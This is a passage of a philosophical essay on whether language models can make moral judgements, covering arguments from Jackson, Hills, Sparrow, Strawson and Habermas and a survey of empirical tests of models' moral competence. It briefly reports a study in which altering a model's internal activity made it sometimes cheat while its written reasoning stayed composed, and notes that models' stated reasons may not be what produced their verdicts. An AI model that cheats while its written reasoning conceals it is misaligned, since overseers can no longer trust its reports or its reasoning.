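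The philosopher Frank Jackson tells a more famous story about colour. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson inferred that the physical facts are not all the facts. Alter (2017), in *Knowledge argument*, reports that some philosophers accept the argument, some deny that Mary learns anything, and others think she does learn something but that this doesn't refute physicalism. Jackson later gave up the argument.

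Semler points out that people on all sides assume Mary has the concept of red before she leaves the room. That seems right, since otherwise she couldn't wonder what red looks like. Semler adds that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and learn from neuroscience why it does. She might guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. If she says that a traffic light is red, she has made a judgement about its colour.

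But the comparison with colour may understate what a machine lacks. Causing pain may be wrong because of how pain feels, whereas how red looks is irrelevant to why drivers should stop at a red light. *Feeling pain for the very first time* (Kahane, 2010) adapts Mary's story to argue that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, or knowledge of what there is reason to do. If this is right, a machine that feels nothing is missing something that matters to ethics, as well as a sensation.

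### Explaining why something is wrong

Someone could apply moral words correctly by following a rule book, like the man in the Chinese room, without understanding why anything is wrong. Semler therefore uses a more demanding test, which the philosopher Alison Hills proposed in 2009. Suppose the man was wrong to forget lunch because he had promised to come and could easily have remembered. On Hills's account, a person who understands why he was wrong can do six things:

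1. Follow the explanation when somebody else gives it.
2. Give the explanation in her own words.
3. Conclude from the facts about the promise that he was wrong, or probably wrong.
4. Draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a babysitter who forgets to turn up.
5. Supply the right explanation if she knows only that the man was wrong.
6. Supply the right explanation if she knows only that the babysitter was wrong.

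Semler argues that these abilities involve reasoning and applying concepts to new situations, neither of which requires consciousness. An examiner could also test these abilities by asking questions.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (Sliwa, 2017) criticises Hills's account as too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. Someone may see at once that a remark was cruel because she remembers hearing one like it, yet be unable to explain why it was cruel. Semler accepts that experience helps, but notes that Sliwa treats feelings as one of several routes to understanding. A machine would have to rely on the other routes.

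Other philosophers object that the six abilities concern only the reasons for a verdict, not what follows from it. A person could have all six and still not see that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't help Véliz much, because a machine could meet the extra requirement if its verdicts counted in its decisions, whether or not it felt anything.

### Why pain matters

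The weakest step in Semler's argument concerns pain. An unfeeling agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler calls this a third-person concept of pain and thinks it is enough for the agent to know its obligations. A crude version would not be enough, since a program that used crying as its test for suffering would condemn vaccinating children, as Véliz points out. A machine could know far more about pain than that, probably enough to judge most cases well. It is harder to say whether it would understand its own judgements.

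A machine could explain that it was wrong to tread on the woman's foot because it hurt her, and could extend that explanation to stamping on somebody's hand. Hills's test can be taken one step further by asking why hurting her was bad. Many people would say it was because of what pain feels like. If that is right, a machine can repeat the explanation but has to take it on trust, like someone who has heard that a film is spoilt by its ending but hasn't seen the film. She can pass the criticism on, and it may be true, but she doesn't understand it as well as someone who sat through the ending.

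Another possible explanation is that pain is bad because the person in pain badly wants it to stop. A machine could understand this without having felt pain, since it can learn what people want and how much they will give up to get it. Some people with certain kinds of brain damage say that they still feel pain but don't mind it, which gives the explanation some support, since it is hard to see what would be so bad about a pain that someone really didn't mind. So whether third-person knowledge is enough depends on what makes pain bad, which is disputed in ethics. Even if wanting is what matters, Véliz could say that it matters only when the wanting is felt.

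Semler also argues that moral understanding always goes beyond our own experience. Someone who has been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression, but people can understand why being a refugee matters without having been one. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

These examples show that understanding doesn't require the particular experience in question, but everyone in them has had some experience. Someone who has been sad but never depressed may not fully understand depression, but she may still understand it better than something that has never felt anything. The octopus example arguably supports Véliz, since we worry about octopuses mainly because we assume their suffering is at least a little like ours. People born unable to feel physical pain presumably know that it is wrong to break someone's arm, but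 even they have felt fear and grief. Semler acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could exist is partly speculative.

On Véliz's view, consciousness gives us understanding. But a zombie, by definition, says exactly what we would say, including about why pain is bad, so this understanding would make no difference to any verdict we reach or any reason we give. That is possible but awkward, because nobody could tell from a judge's words whether she understood them. Many physicalists think that zombies are impossible. If a functional duplicate of a person would have to be conscious, a machine that worked just as we do would have the experience that Véliz requires.

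The argument from pain shows at most that an unfeeling machine would have an incomplete understanding of some wrongs. It is less convincing for wrongs that don't seem to consist in how anybody feels, such as rigging an election or breaking a promise to someone who never finds out. People also often make moral judgements with incomplete understanding. A man who has never been seriously ill can judge that a hospital treated its patients badly, even if a patient would understand better how badly.

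### Adam's app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, relies more on the place of moral decisions in a person's life than on what it takes to understand pain. He draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with a story.

Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to do no more, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will most likely live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. The father is a philosopher who has argued throughout his career for doing whatever is best for the greatest number, although he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. He follows the app's recommendation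 and sleeps easily.

Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good garage decide how to repair his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, and if the advice is wrong, they can tell themselves that they weren't at fault. But if Adam later thinks that he made the wrong choice, he will feel remorse, and he can't excuse himself by saying that the app recommended it.

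Sparrow thinks Adam could choose wrongly, and that this is why the choice is hard, so he doesn't conclude that morality is a matter of opinion. But a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Anyone competent could do Brian's sums for him, but nobody else can make Adam's decision and relieve him of responsibility for it.

Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound coming from someone who has faced a similar choice can be banal printed on a tea towel. Following Gaita, he says that some people have "something to say" about a moral matter because they stand behind their words. We can tell from their lives, faces and voices that they are serious. A machine has no such life or face, so in Sparrow's view it can be neither wise nor foolish, and can advise Adam only as a book can.

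### Taking someone's word for it

Adam would look almost as foolish if he had phoned the panel of experts and done whatever they said. Philosophers have long debated why it seems odd to adopt a moral view purely on someone else's word, even a wise person's. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* cites the philosopher Guy Fletcher, who is troubled by relying entirely on others for a moral view in a way he isn't by relying on them for ordinary facts.

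*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several explanations of why it might be wrong to rely on moral testimony. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. It may also be that we ought to use our own moral understanding, or that deferring to others damages our character. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on a source known to be reliable. The philosopher Erich Matthew Jones goes further, arguing that if testimony can justify other beliefs, it can justify moral ones just as easily.

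If Hills's point about understanding is the right explanation, Adam's mistake was to put somebody else's judgement in place of his own. He would have made the same mistake by deferring to the wisest person alive, so it gives us no reason to deny that the app made a judgement.

A judge also doesn't have to be the person with the dilemma. The friend in the restaurant judges that the man did right, although the choice was his. As with Queloz's argument about choosing a career, it doesn't follow that nobody else can judge Adam's decision just because nobody else can make it for him.

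Sparrow's point about authority is true of much advice. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father can help Adam in ways that a philosophy student can't. But part of the reason is that she knows things the student doesn't, such as which regrets last. And people can often assess a moral claim without knowing who made it. Suppose Adam finds an unsigned note pointing out that his father never said whether he wanted to donate his organs, and that Adam ought to consider what his father would have wanted. Adam can see that this is a good point without knowing whether the writer was a good person, a dishonest one or a machine.

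A person can also judge correctly but lack the standing to reproach anyone. If a man who regularly lets his friends down tells another man off for missing lunch, the second man may fairly reply that someone so unreliable is in no position to criticise. But the criticism might be true, and the hypocrite might understand why, so he has still made a moral judgement. Most of Sparrow's argument concerns this kind of standing, or who has to take the decision, rather than the ability to judge.

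Sparrow's remarks about remorse bear more directly on moral judgement. He thinks a machine can't be ethical because we can't make sense of guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it. This could be extended into a version of Rodogno's argument, applied to remorse, on which someone incapable of remorse doesn't really know what doing wrong is. That version has the same limit as the original, because someone can judge that an act was wrong without fully understanding wrongness.

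Sparrow also says that no amount of output from a machine could remove our doubts about its internal state. Anthropic's study of emotion concepts partly supports him, because when researchers altered the model's internal activity, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed. However, measuring and altering this activity also gave the researchers evidence that Sparrow doesn't consider, though they still couldn't tell whether the model felt anything.

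### Having to answer for a verdict

In a 1962 essay, *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson described what it is to treat somebody as responsible. A man who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second. Resentment, gratitude and indignation are responses to the goodwill or ill will people show. We partly suspend these responses with a very young child or someone who is seriously deranged, and think instead about how to manage, treat or train the person. Strawson thought that if we took only this detached attitude to someone, we could talk to him but only pretend to reason with him.

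Engineers literally train language models, and few people would think it fair to resent one for a bad verdict. Véliz makes a similar point about answerability when she says that people wronged by an algorithm seek redress from those who designed or used it. She thinks that punishing the algorithm would be "mere staging", because a thing that feels and values nothing cannot be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes seriously the possibility that robots themselves could be responsible and suitable subjects of punishment, but concedes that most theorists find the idea ludicrous.

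Children can make moral judgements without being fully answerable. A six-year-old may say that it was wrong of a boy to hit his sister, explain that it hurt her, and insist that it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Adults don't hold her responsible as they would another adult, but it would be strange to deny that she has made a moral judgement. Because she has feelings, her case doesn't help Semler against Véliz. But it shows that a machine's lack of full responsibility wouldn't by itself prevent it from judging.

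In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) bases a related objection on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who talk to understand each other make claims that others can challenge. When the friend tells the man "You were right to stop", she implies that there really was an accident, that stopping was right by standards others could accept, and that she means what she says. Monti argues that a chatbot can't take responsibility for such claims, because it has no experience of the world, no place in a shared social life and no inner states to be sincere about. He calls it a "linguistic machine", meaning that it converses well but isn't a true partner in the conversation.

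Monti also says a chatbot can't contest a rule that its developers impose, such as a ban on a word. This is partly out of date, because a chatbot, like most employees, can argue that a rule is bad but usually can't change it. Monti thinks chatbots could come closer to real dialogue by explaining their answers, for example by showing which training sources mattered most, but that they still wouldn't share a life with the people they talk to.

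His conclusion is about taking part in a moral discussion as an equal, which involves more than making a judgement. Habermas holds that people can justify a moral norm only by discussing it with others, not by working through the arguments alone. By that standard, the friend isn't justifying a norm while she sits alone in the restaurant with the man's text message, but she can still judge that he was right to stop.

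## What language models do when asked for moral verdicts

If the friend described the missed lunch to a language model, the model would almost certainly answer that the man was right to stop, because a stranger's injuries matter more than a lunch appointment. Most people would say the same. But giving the right answer doesn't show that the model has made a moral judgement, just as a student who copies from her neighbour in an exam may get every answer right without knowing the subject.

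In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is producing suitable moral verdicts, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the relevant considerations. Competence in this sense is less demanding than the strong sense in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, since it doesn't require concern for others. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* uses the example of the exam to explain the *Nature* paper.

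### Copying, sensitivity to reasons, or a mixture

Whether a model is copying or is sensitive to reasons depends on which features of a case affect its verdict. Its verdict on the missed lunch might depend on how closely the story resembles text it learned from, in which case the model is copying. It might depend on the promise, the injury and whether the man could help, in which case the model is sensitive to reasons. Or it might depend on all of these and on things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question. Learning from other people's writing doesn't make a model just a copier, since the friend also learned about promises from other people.

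Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from imitation. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, explains that models have effectively memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions and experts' comments on them. Haas and colleagues therefore propose unfamiliar cases designed to reveal when a model is guessing. In one, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child would be the son's half-sibling, so the case sounds a little like incest, but no relatives conceive a child together. A model that condemned the donation as incest would probably be reacting to words associated with a taboo.

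Another obstacle is that the same consideration can matter in one case and not in another, as Dancy argued about reasons. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, whereas the day of the week on which you lie makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want tests that change one detail at a time, sometimes a relevant one and sometimes not, to see whether the verdict changes only when it should. The tests also need to vary the format, because some models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they answered by multiple choice or briefly in their own words.

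Moral views also differ between cultures, so there may be no single set of right answers. A model can argue from several incompatible moral outlooks without consistently holding any of them. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for different cultures, though this wouldn't remove the disagreement. Joshua May, the defender of rationalism and one of these colleagues, doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

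### Rated as highly as an ethicist

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, the program that learned from many people's verdicts and gave short verdicts of its own. Later chatbots could also explain their verdicts, and researchers began to run moral Turing tests, in which people assess moral answers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, used a version in which people guess the source. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. May says that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*.

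*A moral Turing test*, from Google DeepMind, describes experiments in which people read justifications for choices, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Overall they didn't prefer the human justifications, and in particularly difficult moral cases they preferred the machine's. But they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, even if a person had written them. The length of an answer, its typos and its use of "I" also affected whether people agreed.

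These ratings show that models can write convincing moral advice, but not whether the models are copying arguments or responding to reasons, because a copied argument can be as convincing as an original one.

Most other studies up to 2025 had a similar limitation. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference on AI, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models.

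| What researchers examined | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Whether verdicts matched a reference answer | 52 |
| Whether verdicts were consistent | 28 |
| The quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
| Whether the stated reasons really produced the verdict | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues also object that almost all of these papers used cases where someone had already picked out the relevant facts, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. They also don't think matching people's verdicts is the right goal when reasonable people disagree. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can justify them and apply them consistently, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

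### Condemning harmless acts

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes an experiment that gave three models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, stories like the ones Haidt used to study moral dumbfounding, about acts that break a taboo but seem to harm nobody. The models' verdicts followed much the same pattern as people's but were slightly more lenient. How wrong the models rated an act depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful. The researchers conclude that the structure of human moral intuition can emerge from text alone. (GPT-5 also often helped with acts that it had condemned, another case of verdict and conduct coming apart.)

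Copying would explain this result quite well, because a model trained on text by people who find such acts disgusting would learn to call the acts both bothersome and wrong. The correlation doesn't show that anything like being bothered produced the verdict. People have the same pattern of judgement, and it may not be a defect, because those who condemn these acts often don't accept that they are harmless.

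Another human pattern in the models' verdicts is harder to explain by memorisation. In 2024, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues used diagrams of cause and effect to generate new dilemmas. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a digest of this research, GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated harm used as a means as less permissible than harm as a side effect, as people do. Because the dilemmas were new, the models must have learned something more general than answers to particular cases. That might be the kind of structure Mikhail describes, or wording that usually goes with it.

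### The same question in other words

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgements did not hold, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the answers. In a study reported by MINT Lab, 20 models faced 1,730 dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. The models chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time, but even the best ones gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60–80% of the time.

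These results count against the models having responded only to reasons. The models could still have responded partly to reasons, because a label might tip a model that finds two options almost equally good, just as a rounding error might tip an undecided person in the simulation argument. That explanation works less well for clear cases. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional text shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly obvious.

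People are also swayed by things that shouldn't matter. The order in which philosophers hear trolley cases can affect their verdicts, but nobody concludes that philosophers don't make moral judgements. So a model's sensitivity to wording can't by itself show that it isn't judging. The size of the effect still matters, and in 2025 Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported that language models showed amplified human biases in moral decisions. The kind of mistake matters too. Changing a verdict because somebody relabelled the options seems stranger than being influenced by the previous case, which might have reminded the judge of something relevant.

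### Picking out what matters

A judge has to pick out the relevant facts of a situation before weighing them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice when information was missing. On standard cases, GPT-4o did better than non-experts on four of these five abilities. But when the researchers mixed the relevant facts in with many irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words, several models did worse than people, which suggested that the models had relied partly on cues in the wording. The experiments used only a dozen cases, which Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, now considers too few.

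Newer models have done much better on a larger test. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated the test with distractions, such as an emotional story before the case, irrelevant details added to it, or an unrelated chat. Some of the emotional stories came from Shaw and colleagues' experiment.

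The researchers compared a model's lists by turning them into vectors and measuring the angle between them, which gives a score of 1 for vectors that point the same way. Lists for the same case with and without distractions scored 0.80 to 0.86 on average, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A much smaller and older model did far worse, so the test can detect failure.

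This is good evidence against the crudest kind of copying, in which any emotional language triggers a moral response. Kilov and colleagues warn that stable answers aren't necessarily good, because a model that listed "harm, fairness and trust" for every case would be perfectly stable. The scores for unrelated cases make that unlikely here, because such a model would score just as highly on them.

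A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the clearest examples of each kind of moral concern, partly by vocabulary. The models may therefore have had an easier task than in the 2025 experiment, which avoided morally loaded words. Listing what matters is also different from giving a verdict. An emotional story could leave a model's list unchanged but still affect how it weighs the items, so the new result doesn't show that the problem Shaw and colleagues found has gone away.

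### Philosophers' checklists

In 2025 Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should contain. The best models' answers covered about 60–75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair because the philosophers had been asked for checklists and the models for open-ended answers. They asked models to write checklists for 100 of the cases, and had another language model check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

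| Model | Score for an open-ended answer | Score for a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The leading models also made many relevant points that the philosophers had left out. 44% of the philosophers' items broke the benchmark's rule about how general an item should be, and rewriting those items raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points. So the first results probably underestimated the models.

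But the small models in the bottom two rows did nearly as well on the checklists as the leading ones, and Mistral 7B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing considerations seems easy for a language model, or the automatic marker may have been generous. A good list shows that a model can identify what people tend to consider relevant, which it could have learned by copying. The leading models stand out only when they have to turn the considerations into an analysis. People can also have one ability without the other, like Damasio's patient Elliot, who could list his options but not choose between them.

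### Rebuilding an argument

*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied whether models share people's values, and neglected whether they can work out what those values imply in a given case. In July, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues reported a first attempt to test this ability in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026). They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on the three main traditions in ethics and asked models to supply the conclusion given the premises, or the premises given the conclusion.

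One of their examples is an argument about a machine that would give you nothing but pleasure and cut you off from reality. If pleasure were all that mattered, refusing to plug in would be irrational. But refusing is not irrational, because friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves. The model has to supply the conclusion that pleasure isn't the only thing of value.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a measure called F1, which has a maximum of 1. It combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the model finds:

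F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that gives the one right conclusion along with two wrong ones has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores only 0.5. The models often listed several conclusions. Sometimes they also split one correct claim into two halves, and the automatic marker gave no credit for either half.

When the researchers told five newer models how many premises to look for, scores rose sharply. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions. Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most of the models. As Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, much of the apparent weakness therefore came from how they asked and marked the questions. They had no human scores for comparison, so nobody knows whether people would do better.

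The researchers also removed the encyclopedia passage, leaving only the premises. This barely hurt the models' scores and often improved them. They infer that the models already knew these famous arguments. The test therefore can't separate reasoning from memory very well. New arguments would be a better test, just as the sperm donation case is a better test than the trolley problem.

### Verdicts that fit together

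In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes local moral competence, which is reasoning well about one case, from global moral competence, which requires judgements about different cases to make sense together. He is increasingly confident that AI systems have local competence, at least when they only have to analyse a case rather than act. He thinks their global competence is weaker. His view deserves weight, but he co-wrote the survey, the two studies of distractions, and the study of checklists, so much of the optimistic evidence comes from one research group.

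Lazar and colleagues tested coherence with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of a statement ranked by how good they were. One ladder might run from saving a single life to saving thousands. A model had to choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose saving a hundred people over another outcome at least as often as it chooses saving ten people over that outcome. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence. A model trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns it into an assistant, scored 10%.

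The low score of the untrained model suggests that imitating text doesn't produce coherent values, perhaps because so many people with different values wrote the text. Later training evidently makes models much more coherent, though not enough to rule out a mixture. Lazar and colleagues also found that models were more coherent on subjects close to that training than on others. Lazar suspects that on unfamiliar subjects they revert to the incoherence of the untrained model, but he hasn't tested this yet.

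In a 2024 study, Nunes and colleagues compared the moral values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 stated on a questionnaire with their verdicts on specific cases. The models' stated values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their verdicts, compared with 17% to 38% for people. People evidently don't apply their stated values very consistently, but these models were even less consistent. Both models are now old, and the result may not hold for recent ones.

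*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' verdicts with people's on real dilemmas. The models agreed with people on dilemmas where most people gave the same verdict. Where people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. That is a fault if we want a model to represent public opinion, but not necessarily if we want it to judge, since a single person's verdicts don't reflect that range either. The tendency to side with the majority is more worrying, because a model that only estimated what most people think would also do this.

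### What answers can't reveal

Behavioural tests can provide evidence that a model isn't just copying. If it changes its verdict when an ambulance crew is already at the roadside, changes it back when the injured person turns out to be the man's daughter, and ignores the day of the week, it probably isn't repeating a remembered answer. Similar results across enough new cases would make it very hard to believe that the model is only matching words.

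But such tests would struggle to distinguish a model that weighs the promise against the stranger's need from one that predicts what most people would say after weighing them. The two would give the same verdict wherever most people respond to the right reasons, so researchers would need cases where most people are wrong, and they have no agreed answer to mark the models against in those cases.

Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Samway and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. People often can't explain their own verdicts either, so the quality of a model's explanation doesn't prove whether it is competent or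 copying.

Researchers have already found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to emotions, and altered them to see what the model does. They could look in the same way for a pattern that represents the stranger's need and another that represents what most people would approve of. If weakening the pattern for need changed the verdict on the missed lunch, and weakening the pattern for approval did not, that would be good evidence that the model was responding to the need itself. If the model still cited the stranger's need after it had stopped affecting the verdict, that would show that the explanation was a rationalisation.

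These experiments would be hard to interpret, because a pattern that is active when a story mentions need may also carry other information, and altering it could disrupt the model in unintended ways. They also wouldn't show whether the model felt anything for the stranger.

Lazar also asks whether sentimentalism would be supported if a model's moral judgements could be shown to depend on the patterns that play the part of emotions. Such a finding would show that something like emotion helps cause one machine's verdicts. To show that emotion is part of what moral judgement is, sentimentalists would also have to explain why another machine that reached its verdicts without those patterns wasn't making moral judgements.
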